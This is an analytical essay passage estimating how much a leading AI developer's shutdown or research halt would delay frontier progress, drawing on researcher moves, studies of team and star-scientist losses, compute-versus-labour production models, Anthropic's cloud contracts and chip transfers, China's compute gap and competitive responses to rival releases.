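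In the largest recent case, Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026, where he had worked since 1999, to start Discovery Loop with several top researchers. The Week's *Google* (2026) reported that they seemed to have left on good terms, since Google's parent, Alphabet, had invested in the new company. By December it had raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 people, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. Discovery Loop aims to speed up scientific progress with AI, so it may never compete with Google to build the most capable general models. But its first funding round was almost ten times the size of Anthropic's, which suggests that if a developer closed, its well-known researchers could quickly raise money for a new one.

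### Joining a larger company

The largest threatened move, from OpenAI to Microsoft in November 2023, never took place. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17. Three days later, Microsoft announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would lead a new research group there, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. Altman returned to OpenAI within a week, so we can't tell from this episode how much work would have been lost in a mass move.

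The crisis at OpenAI shows how quickly almost all of a developer's staff could have moved. Microsoft already ran OpenAI's models in its own data centres, had rights to much of OpenAI's technology and was offering jobs to everyone at OpenAI. The employees also had a leader to follow and a strong financial motive, because the crisis threatened a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If a company closed because its leaders feared their own work, its staff would probably disagree more about where to go.

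In 2024 three large companies hired the leaders of smaller AI developers and paid to license their technology, without buying the developers outright.

| Developer | Date | Hired by | Who moved | A later release by the hiring company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | March 2024 | Microsoft | Two of three founders and most of about 70 staff | MAI-1-preview, August 2025 |
| Adept | June 2024 | Amazon | The chief executive, several co-founders and other staff | Nova Act, March 2025 |
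| Character.AI | August 2024 | Google | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 |

Google's progress after its deal with Character.AI is the easiest to see. Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of Character.AI and co-inventor of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, became one of Gemini's technical leaders. Less than eight months later, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in a popular ranking based on users' votes. But Google already had a large team working on Gemini, so the new arrivals can explain only part of this progress.

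Microsoft took 17 months to release MAI-1-preview, which entered the same ranking in 13th place. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI restricted Microsoft's own frontier work until October 2025, so this doesn't necessarily reflect badly on the people from Inflection. Amazon's Nova Act, which operates a web browser for its user, resembled what Adept had been building. The Adept team probably helped Amazon enter that market sooner, but it did not advance the frontier.

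Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all stopped building their own frontier models. These are some of the clearest recent withdrawals by AI developers, but they probably caused no measurable delay. None of the three was a leading developer, and many of their researchers ended up with more chips than before.

The hiring companies also did not always keep the people they had paid to hire. Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). In the same week, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. *The AI talent war just escalated* (Lacsina, 2026) treated his move as part of a wider contest for researchers.

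### Developers that lost their leaders and carried on

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with 11 co-founders. According to headlines collected on DoNews' *xAI* page, one resigned in January 2026 because of Lyme disease, two more left within 48 hours in February, and all 11 had gone by March 30. By then Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had bought xAI, and in May it dissolved xAI as a separate company.

In August Musk reportedly told staff that xAI had "fallen behind" (Pearl, 2026, *Not 'Used to Losing'*). SpaceX had just paid $60 billion for Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. In November it laid off about 60 people who had worked on Grok's image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

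TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026) reports that LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made this judgment because xAI's founding team had left. He may be right, but people also leave companies that are already in trouble, and Musk was reorganising xAI while its founders were leaving. The sequence of events isn't enough to separate the effect of the departures from the effect of whatever caused them.

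Google, by contrast, lost Shazeer and Jumper in June 2026 and Dean in August, when Demis Hassabis also gave up the daily management of Google DeepMind, yet it reached first place in October with Gemini 4. Google is much larger than xAI was, and losing a few famous people doesn't stop a large developer within months. Any harm might not appear until 2027, however, because Google's researchers must have started on Gemini 4 well before some of these departures.

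### Whether people work as well after a move

Estimates of delay often assume that researchers who change employers remain as productive as before. The best evidence comes from other professions. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, followed star security analysts, who advise investors on companies' shares. On average, analysts who changed firms did worse immediately and for at least five years. The drop was largest for those who moved alone or to a less capable firm. Those who moved to an equally capable firm did worse for only two years, and those who brought colleagues or moved to a better firm showed no significant decline.

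If a leading AI developer closed, most of its staff could make the better kind of move, to an equally strong rival and perhaps in groups. But for someone who moved alone, even a two-year dip in performance would be long compared with the weeks or months that separate the leading developers.

Moving alone hurts researchers' work partly because people learn how to work with particular colleagues. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, measured the value of this experience using American patent and tax records. They identified 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger and the 14,150 surviving inventors who had shared a patent with one of them. For comparison, they matched each dead inventor to a living one of the same age with the same number of patent applications, and followed the collaborators of both groups.

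The two groups of collaborators had similar careers until the deaths. Eight years later, inventors who had lost a collaborator earned 4 percent less than the comparison suggested they would have, and their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15 percent lower. The loss was greater for those who had worked closely with the inventor who died. Co-workers at the same firm who had never shared a patent with that inventor had no comparable loss, so general disruption at the firm was not the main cause. Jaravel and colleagues also found that a partnership became more valuable with experience, and that a good initial match could not explain the results.

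If a company closed, whole teams would scatter, and each researcher could lose many collaborators at once. But they would still be alive and could join the same new employer. Jaravel and colleagues studied teams that applied for a patent in 2002, along with their members' other applications between 1997 and 2007. Even among patents that belonged to a different organisation, 22 percent included at least one other member of the same team.

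Colleagues also lose a source of ideas when they lose an exceptional researcher. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. It covered 5,267 pairs of one of these scientists and a surviving co-author at an American medical school. It matched each co-author with a similar scientist whose own eminent collaborator had not died, and compared their publications before and after the death.

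The survivors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. If the stars had mainly supplied a skill their collaborators lacked, recent and close collaborators should have suffered most, but Azoulay and colleagues found only a small and statistically insignificant difference. The loss was larger for people who worked on topics similar to the star's, but no larger for those whose star was well connected to the main funding agency. The most likely explanation is that the stars had given their colleagues ideas they couldn't get elsewhere.

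The closest parallel to a shutdown is a bankruptcy, since many people lose the same employer at once. Baghai, Silva and Ye (2024), in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, found that American inventors produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt, and that those who relied on teamwork suffered most. They lost less if an industrial company bought the bankrupt firm or if former collaborators moved together. In an earlier summary of the project, *Bankruptcy and teams*, Baghai and Silva (2019) called the overall losses modest even for team inventors, and reported weak statistical evidence that inventors who worked alone became more productive. A leading AI developer that closed by choice would probably disrupt its researchers' work less than a bankruptcy would, because it could plan the closure and its staff would have plenty of job offers.

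### Whether outsiders fill the gap

When a researcher stops working on a subject, others may take it over. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied how the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists affected their fields. They grouped papers on similar topics into small subfields, then compared each subfield that had lost its eminent scientist with a similar one whose eminent scientist was still alive.

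After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. The second group was much larger, so within five years its extra papers had made up for the collaborators' decline. Most of the newcomers had not competed with the star, and many had never worked in the subfield. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The researchers who ran the study think that outsiders had hesitated to challenge a leading figure who was still active.

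This supports the replacement argument over several years but not over several months, because the newcomers arrived gradually. The result may also apply poorly to AI. The researchers warn against extending it to fields organised differently, such as "big science", in which expensive equipment confines the work to a few large teams. Frontier AI has come to resemble big science. A biologist can enter a new subfield with a modest laboratory and a grant, but an outsider trying to replace a leading AI developer needs an enormous number of chips. The companies best placed to fill the gap are therefore the developer's existing competitors.

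### How many departures would halve progress

On the forum LessWrong, a user named Coelho asked how many technical researchers would have to quit to halve the speed of frontier AI progress over the next year. Coelho assumed that someone could pick the most important people at all the top companies, and that the companies could immediately hire replacements.

One reader estimated with 75 percent confidence that it would take the loss of between 25 and 1,000 people to halve progress, and probably no more than 250. The reader roughly doubled the reported staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to allow for growth and got 25,000, so the top 1 percent would be 250 people. The reader guessed that losing the best 100 might halve progress and widened the range to allow for error.

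The reader admitted having "no domain relevant info" and being "poorly calibrated". The calculation treats all 25,000 employees as researchers and ignores what they learn from one another. While writing the answer, the reader learned that about 50 top staff had apparently left OpenAI, and raised the estimate. The estimate is still a guess, but the reader was right to be uncertain about how unequally researchers contribute.

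Coelho suggested elsewhere that contributions might follow the 80/20 rule, in which the top fifth of people do four-fifths of the work, among about 10,000 researchers. Under the usual mathematical form of this rule, called a Pareto distribution, the top fraction *p* of researchers contributes a share

S(p) = p^k, where k = log 0.8 / log 0.2 ≈ 0.139

Setting S(p) to 0.5 gives p = 0.5^(1/k), or about 0.67 percent, so 67 people do half the work. If the top fifth did only half the work, the answer would be 2,000, about 30 times as many. The result therefore depends heavily on the top fifth's share of the work, which is assumed rather than measured.

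Both figures also assume that nobody else takes over the missing people's work. In the study of sudden deaths, co-authors lost only 5 to 8 percent of their output. Many people at an AI company could probably do a senior researcher's job reasonably well, so halving progress would probably take far more than 67 departures, unless a few people have ideas that nobody around them can replace. All these people would also have to leave the field, but if one company closed, most of its employees would probably join another.

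### Shutting down compared with halting

Suppose a fraction *f* of a developer's researchers go to rivals, and each is *r* times as productive there as before. The share of the developer's research effort that the frontier loses is

loss = 1 − f × r

If the developer shuts down and 60 percent of its researchers join rivals, working at 80 percent of their former productivity for the first year, the frontier loses 52 percent of the developer's research effort that year. If it halts capabilities research but keeps paying its staff, perhaps only 10 percent join rivals, and at the same reduced productivity the loss is 92 percent. If three leading developers began with equal research effort, the shutdown would remove about 17 percent of their combined effort and the halt about 31 percent. These percentages are illustrative, but a halt should still remove more effort than a shutdown as long as it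 keeps most researchers from joining rivals.

This calculation treats research effort as if it translated directly into progress. If rivals are short of chips rather than people, they will gain less from hiring a closed company's staff, and the two kinds of withdrawal will differ less.

The formula also omits the methods that departing researchers bring to a rival along with their labour. In the earlier example, a rival was due to reach a capability on June 22, three weeks after the leader. If the leader's former staff save the rival two weeks of work, it gets there on June 8 and the delay shrinks to one week. If they save it more than three weeks, the capability arrives earlier than it would have without the shutdown. This could happen if each company had secrets the other lacked and the staff moved early enough for the rival to use the leader's.

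Anthropic's postponement of its next model is a small-scale test of keeping staff employed during a delay. Rojas reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security work indefinitely before the reassignments that accompanied the postponement. Amodei expects ongoing research to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. A full halt in capabilities research would require redirecting many more people and would leave less room to catch up.

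It is uncertain how many researchers would stay. Some capabilities researchers would rather build stronger models than work on safety, and rivals would offer them a lot of money. But Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its responsible practices, and people who chose an employer for that reason may be slow to leave for a less careful one. Researchers would also have fewer places to go if several developers slowed down together. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

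Even a developer with good retention will lose many of its researchers over a long halt. If 10 percent of the remaining researchers leave for rivals each year, 27 percent will have gone after three years and 41 percent after five. Those who stay will also have less recent experience of frontier training. A company can keep nearly all of its researchers away from rivals during a halt of a few months, but a halt that lasts several years increasingly resembles a slow shutdown.

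## Whether chips or ideas limit the replacement

A rival that hires the departing company's researchers also needs chips for them to use. If compute limits progress, the new staff will spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run, and the delay depends mainly on who gets the company's chips. If ideas limit progress, extra chips add little without people who know what to try, so the delay depends on where the researchers go. Both probably matter, and economists have a standard way to express how much.

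### Combining chips and researchers

The usual formula is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is research output per year, K is compute and L is research labour. The weight a sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The exponent r sets how easily more of one makes up for less of the other, and the elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1 − r). Compute and labour are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either limits how much the other can add to output.

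K and L are measured in multiples of what a rival has today, so K, L and Y all start at 1. If a and r are both 0.5 and the rival doubles its researchers but keeps the same chips, its output becomes (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × √2)² ≈ 1.46.

| r | Elasticity of substitution | Output with twice the researchers | Output with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.46 | No ceiling |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 |
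| −4 | 0.2 | 1.17 | 1.19 |

Doubling both inputs doubles output for any value of r. When r is negative, adding labour with compute fixed can only raise output up to a ceiling, because the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, leaving only the compute term.

Suppose three equal developers do all the frontier research and one shuts down. If the other two each hire half its researchers but get none of its chips, each has 1.5 times as many researchers as before. Total research output then falls by 18 percent if r is 0.5, 20 percent if r is −1 and 24 percent if r is −4. The losses are the same if they get the chips but not the researchers, because a is 0.5. Nothing is lost if they get both, and a third is lost if they get neither, as in a halt where the company keeps its staff and data centres. The loss therefore depends less on r than on whether the other two developers get the researchers,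 the chips or both.

If research output falls, progress might slow by a smaller percentage, since rival companies often duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of automated AI research, represents this duplication with a parameter, λ. If λ is 0.5, for example, a 20 percent fall in research output slows progress by about 11 percent.

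### Evidence on substitution

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more easily a company can use one in place of the other, the more it should respond by increasing its compute per researcher. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes r about 0.61 and suggests that a rival could get a lot out of extra researchers without extra chips.

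But total compute may be the wrong measure, because some ideas can only be tested at close to the size of a frontier model, and frontier models keep growing. Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute, its best model took 100 units to train, and a useful test needs 1 percent of a full training run. The company can run 100 tests. If the training run then grows tenfold while research compute only doubles, the company can run only 20.

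When Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, the result reversed. These experiments had become more expensive relative to researchers, because training runs had grown faster than the price of compute had fallen. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

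The data can't show which version is right. They consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff figures include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, as one news report had suggested for OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 percent of research and development compute and final training runs 10 percent. Assuming the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the second result could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

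Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure how much each team achieves. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In the formula above, honest answers to the first two questions would be enough to calculate a and r.

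The closest thing to such a survey so far is Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that their employer had 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of tasks was already waiting for compute. They still guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. The extra workers could fix subtle bugs, stop failing experiments early and learn more from small experiments, though some methods don't work at small scale. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-2.

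With a at 0.5, a 900-fold increase in labour that speeds up progress by 2 to 20 times implies an r between −1 and about −0.07. The two ends of that range give very different results for a very large number of AI researchers, but similar results for smaller changes. Doubling the researchers raises output to 1.33 times its original level at one end and 1.41 times at the other. The range rests on weak evidence, interviews with five people from the interviewers' own professional networks, but a somewhat negative r also fits the companies' behaviour. They pay very large sums for both leading researchers and chips, which would make little sense if the two had to be used in fixed proportion and one were in surplus.

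The weight a is almost as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. A company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to its effect on output, so this estimate suggests an a of two-thirds. With r at −1, doubling the researchers would multiply output by 1.2, while doubling the chips would multiply it by 1.5. But an estimate for OpenAI in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives labour two-thirds of the weight.

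### Ideas that need scale

Chips and ideas are also hard to separate, because some of the best ideas only help much with a lot of compute. According to one estimate, better methods cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by training small language models with and without particular improvements. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and at small scale all those they tested cut it by less than a factor of ten combined.

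The transformer was the major exception. Its advantage over the LSTM, an older network design, was 7.9-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. It was about 350-fold when extrapolated to 2023 training budgets. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and a later change in how developers balance model size against training data account for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

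If this pattern still holds, the same method helps a company more when it has more chips. Google or OpenAI could get nearly the full benefit of what former Anthropic researchers know, while a start-up or a Chinese follower would get less. A company with few chips may also fail to recognise a good idea, since it can look unremarkable in small tests. But the evidence for this is indirect. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the study does not cover reasoning models, whose training may behave differently.

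Whitfill, Snodin and Becker take the case for compute further by assuming that experiments are the only input to better methods. They model the growth of AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability. The horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and over time efficiency grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, the horizon's growth is therefore proportional to the growth of compute, so halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by half. Adding researchers to the model reduces that cut only slightly, from 50 percent to about 45 percent.

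The model implies long delays if spending slows. Using OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues calculated that AI would reach 50 percent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay was seven years. The dates are outdated because they start from a trend in which the horizon doubled every seven months, and the horizon has since been doubling faster. The proportional relationship also underlies proposals to cap research compute, and it affects estimates of the delay from a withdrawal.

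In this model, a rival's progress depends on its own compute. If a leader stops and its rivals' compute grows as planned, they continue at their old speed, and the shutdown causes a one-time delay about as long as their lag behind the leader. If they take over the leader's chips, they progress faster than planned. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips doubles every seven months. A rival that gets half the chips of an equally large competitor has 1.5 times as many as before, which is equivalent to about four months of normal growth. Four months is a high estimate because other customers would also bid for the chips. But the median lag between the American leaders is only 47 days, so if compute is the limit, a shutdown that frees the leader's chips could bring some later capabilities forward. People who want a company to close usually give this possibility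 too little attention.

### Who owns the chips

A developer that rents its chips has little say over who uses them next. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, explains that Anthropic's models run mostly on chips in data centres that belong to cloud providers. Epoch AI lists SpaceX as the owner of Colossus 1, once the world's largest AI data centre, and Anthropic as its user. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a separate financial vehicle bought some of Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, most of it guaranteed by the chip company Broadcom, so if Anthropic closed, the vehicle's lenders would want another company to lease the chips quickly.

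Anthropic's contracts became public in October and November 2026, when it filed to sell shares. The minimum payments in the table come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the other terms come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract |
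| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | The same, or for capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic owes the first three minimums whether or not it uses the chips. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts its obligations as of November 10, including leases and purchases from other suppliers, at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September. That $70.7 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. Not all of the total is firm. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) reports that an amendment eight days earlier described $213.8 billion as conditional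 or open to cancellation.

These contracts make it expensive to halt research and leave the chips idle. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.4 billion to serve customers. Zinner puts the company's total compute and infrastructure costs for the same period lower, at 55 percent of revenue, or about $9 billion, so the two must define the costs differently. By either account, research takes most of the money. A company that stopped this research would have to fill the freed chips with customer work or safety experiments, pay for idle machines, or negotiate their return to suppliers.

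Some of Anthropic's chip suppliers are also its rivals. If Anthropic gave up the chips it rents from Google, Google could use them for Gemini. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, has said it may want its chips back. In Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, Musk denies having committed to lease out Colossus for years. Unlike Anthropic, Google owns most of its chips, so if it withdrew, it could decline to rent them out.

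### How quickly a rival could use them

SpaceX's deal with Anthropic shows how quickly one developer can gain the use of another's chips. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison, the companies signed their first agreements in May 2026, and the capacity would build up during May and June. Anthropic therefore expected to be using a competitor's data centre within about two months. The deal is the closest thing so far to a transfer of chips from a developer that had fallen behind to one of the leaders, although SpaceX kept part of the site to train its next model.

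Leaving a compute contract takes a little longer. If Anthropic or SpaceX gives notice as soon as their contracts allow, the first agreement will end by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A company that closed suddenly and stopped paying could lose its capacity sooner. Suppliers would have little trouble finding a new customer now. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short contracts, at much higher prices than under its long ones, which suggests that there was little spare capacity.

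The new tenant's software also has to work on the chips. A developer writes low-level routines for a particular kind of chip, along with programs that divide a training run among thousands of chips and recover when some fail. Most of the industry uses Nvidia's chips and its CUDA software, so OpenAI could move onto the Nvidia chips at SpaceX's sites fairly easily. A developer that had never used Google's chips would need to rewrite and test much of this code before moving onto them. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's chips would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, including reconfiguring its systems.

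Switching hardware can delay a model as well as being expensive. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reported that DeepSeek's next model was late because the company tried to train it on Huawei's chips. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable" and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

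A rival already familiar with the hardware could probably take over a closed company's chips within about three months. If its next training run took another three months, the first model to benefit would appear half a year after the closure. The extra chips would come too late to shorten the delay to a capability due within weeks, but they could shorten the delay to one a year away.

### Why Chinese companies could not take a leader's place

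If the American leaders stopped together, Chinese developers would be the next to replace them, but they have far fewer chips. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that the campus has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the campus's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projects 141,000 by early 2028. Google had a site of about Horinger's current size in August 2024, so by this measure China is 27 months behind.

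China is short of good chips, in large part because of American export controls. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy, is especially scarce. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Buildings and electricity are not in short supply. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, compared with 56 in the United States.

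In November the United States moved to block both smuggled Nvidia chips and chips rented abroad (Parekh 2026, in *AI*), so Chinese companies probably couldn't rent the leaders' empty data centres either. Any chips that Anthropic gave up would go to customers that American law allows, most of them American.

Yet Chinese models trail American ones by only about five to eight months, much less than 27 months. A country's largest site is an imperfect measure of its total compute, and Chinese developers also train on Nvidia chips elsewhere. But part of the difference probably comes from Chinese developers copying the leaders' methods and outputs, which spares them many experiments. After a joint American halt, they would have to run those experiments on the chips they have, so the compute gap makes a delay much longer than the current lag more likely.

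### When chips do the research

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so compute can stand in for researchers as well as running their experiments. Whitfill and Wu write the total research labour at a company as

L = H + A × K_inf / c

where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute available for running AI systems, A is the efficiency of the company's methods and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs. The second term is the number of AI researchers that the company can run. The formula assumes that each of them can do everything a person can.

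Suppose a rival has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AI systems that do the work of 4,000 more. If it hires 500 researchers from a company that has closed, its research labour grows by 10 percent. If it instead gets 50 percent more chips and splits them between AI researchers and experiments as before, its AI systems can do the work of 6,000 people. Its research labour then grows by 40 percent, and it also has 50 percent more compute for experiments.

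AI does not yet replace researchers so completely. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in one survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and that Anthropic's staff put the figure at about four for Claude Mythos Preview. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research as a set of tasks that all need doing, some of which only people can do. Additional AI labour is worth less while those tasks remain, but fewer tasks require people as models improve.

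More AI researchers would also need to run more experiments, and a chip can't run an AI researcher and an experiment at the same time. If r is strongly negative, the rival would soon have thousands of AI researchers waiting for results and would do better to use its new chips for experiments. Nobody outside the companies knows how they now divide their compute between AI researchers and experiments. Either way, chips matter more relative to staff as research becomes more automated. A halt in which the company uses its spare chips to serve more customers has a related weakness, because some of those customers may be using its models to do AI research.

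## Whether the leader sets the pace of its rivals' spending

A leading developer can speed up its rivals without teaching them anything technical. Its sales show them how much customers will pay for AI, and its success threatens their business, so they spend more and work faster. If this effect is large, the leader's withdrawal would not only end its research but also slow the remaining companies.

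OpenAI has given its rivals both technical and commercial knowledge. Its o1 model showed them that a training method worked. ChatGPT mainly showed them that a great many people wanted a chatbot, since Google had already demonstrated a similar system, LaMDA, in May 2021 without releasing it to the public. Rivals would keep this knowledge if OpenAI withdrew. By 2026 every developer knows that people will pay for AI, so a withdrawal would mostly remove the competitive threat from OpenAI.

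A threat can also lead a company to release a model earlier without building it any earlier. Since the frontier includes unreleased models, an earlier release advances it only if the revenue or attention it brings speeds up later research.

### Four responses to a rival's product

The best evidence that the leader sets the pace of its rivals' spending is Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. Within three weeks the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, and opened it to the public in March. Bard at first ran on a version of LaMDA, a language model Google had already developed. But in April Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and in December the combined group released Gemini. Alphabet's capital spending barely rose in 2023,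 from $31.5 billion to $32.3 billion, then jumped to $52.5 billion in 2024. ChatGPT probably did speed up Google's research, but most of the extra spending came more than a year later, and some of it would have happened anyway as language models improved.

DeepSeek's R1 had a more visible effect on share prices than on research. On January 27, 2025, a week after its release, the chip company Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", and the company released a small reasoning model, o3-mini, on January 31. But before R1 came out, he had promised to release o3-mini within a couple of weeks. In February Alphabet announced plans to spend $75 billion in 2025, far more than the year before. Companies prepare such budgets over months, so R1 can explain little of the increase.

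Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, and on December 1 OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red", according to press reports of an internal memo. He postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents so that staff could improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later, but its executives said it had been in the works for months. The code red may have brought the release forward by days or weeks. Moving staff to ChatGPT might also have helped research, but much of the work concerned the product's speed and reliability.

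The latest episode began on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Two weeks later The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that Anthropic might release a new model to counter it. A week before that report, Amodei had called on the whole industry to slow down. Astra already accounted for about 13 percent of the business spending on AI tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with 8 percent for Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, customers had spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.

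Reuters' sources described a decision that Anthropic had not yet made. The company was still evaluating the model's safety and weighing the cost of new models against its need for profits. The sources did not say that it had moved a release date forward, and a model nearly ready for sale must in any case result from earlier research.

In 2022 Google had plenty of room to try harder, because it had the researchers, the chips, an unreleased chatbot and large profits. The leading developers have much less unused capacity now. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet's shares fell more than 7 percent in a day in July after it raised its spending plans and revealed that its free cash flow had turned negative for the first time since it went public in 2004. A company in that position is probably limited more by its finances than by a lack of competition. Google's response to ChatGPT therefore probably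 overstates how much a leader speeds up its rivals today.

### The estimate of three to five months

In a 2023 forum discussion, a critic of Anthropic guessed that over the previous nine months the company's existence had shortened the timeline to transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) by three to five months. The critic based this mainly on the belief that OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because Anthropic was close behind. Google was not yet a serious competitor, the critic argued, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have waited longer at each stage. The critic also thought the rivalry had led to two significant product features that would not otherwise have appeared.

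The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had hurried ChatGPT out partly because they worried that a rival would release a chatbot first. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT's success can't have affected the timing of that training. Competition could still have affected when OpenAI released GPT-4.

Another participant objected that it was "a big leap" to conclude that an earlier product meant an earlier transformative system. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, research would have continued, and the companies already at the frontier had enough money to work at close to full speed. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it arrived. A later ChatGPT would have delayed politicians' interest in AI, so an early release may also have brought regulation forward.

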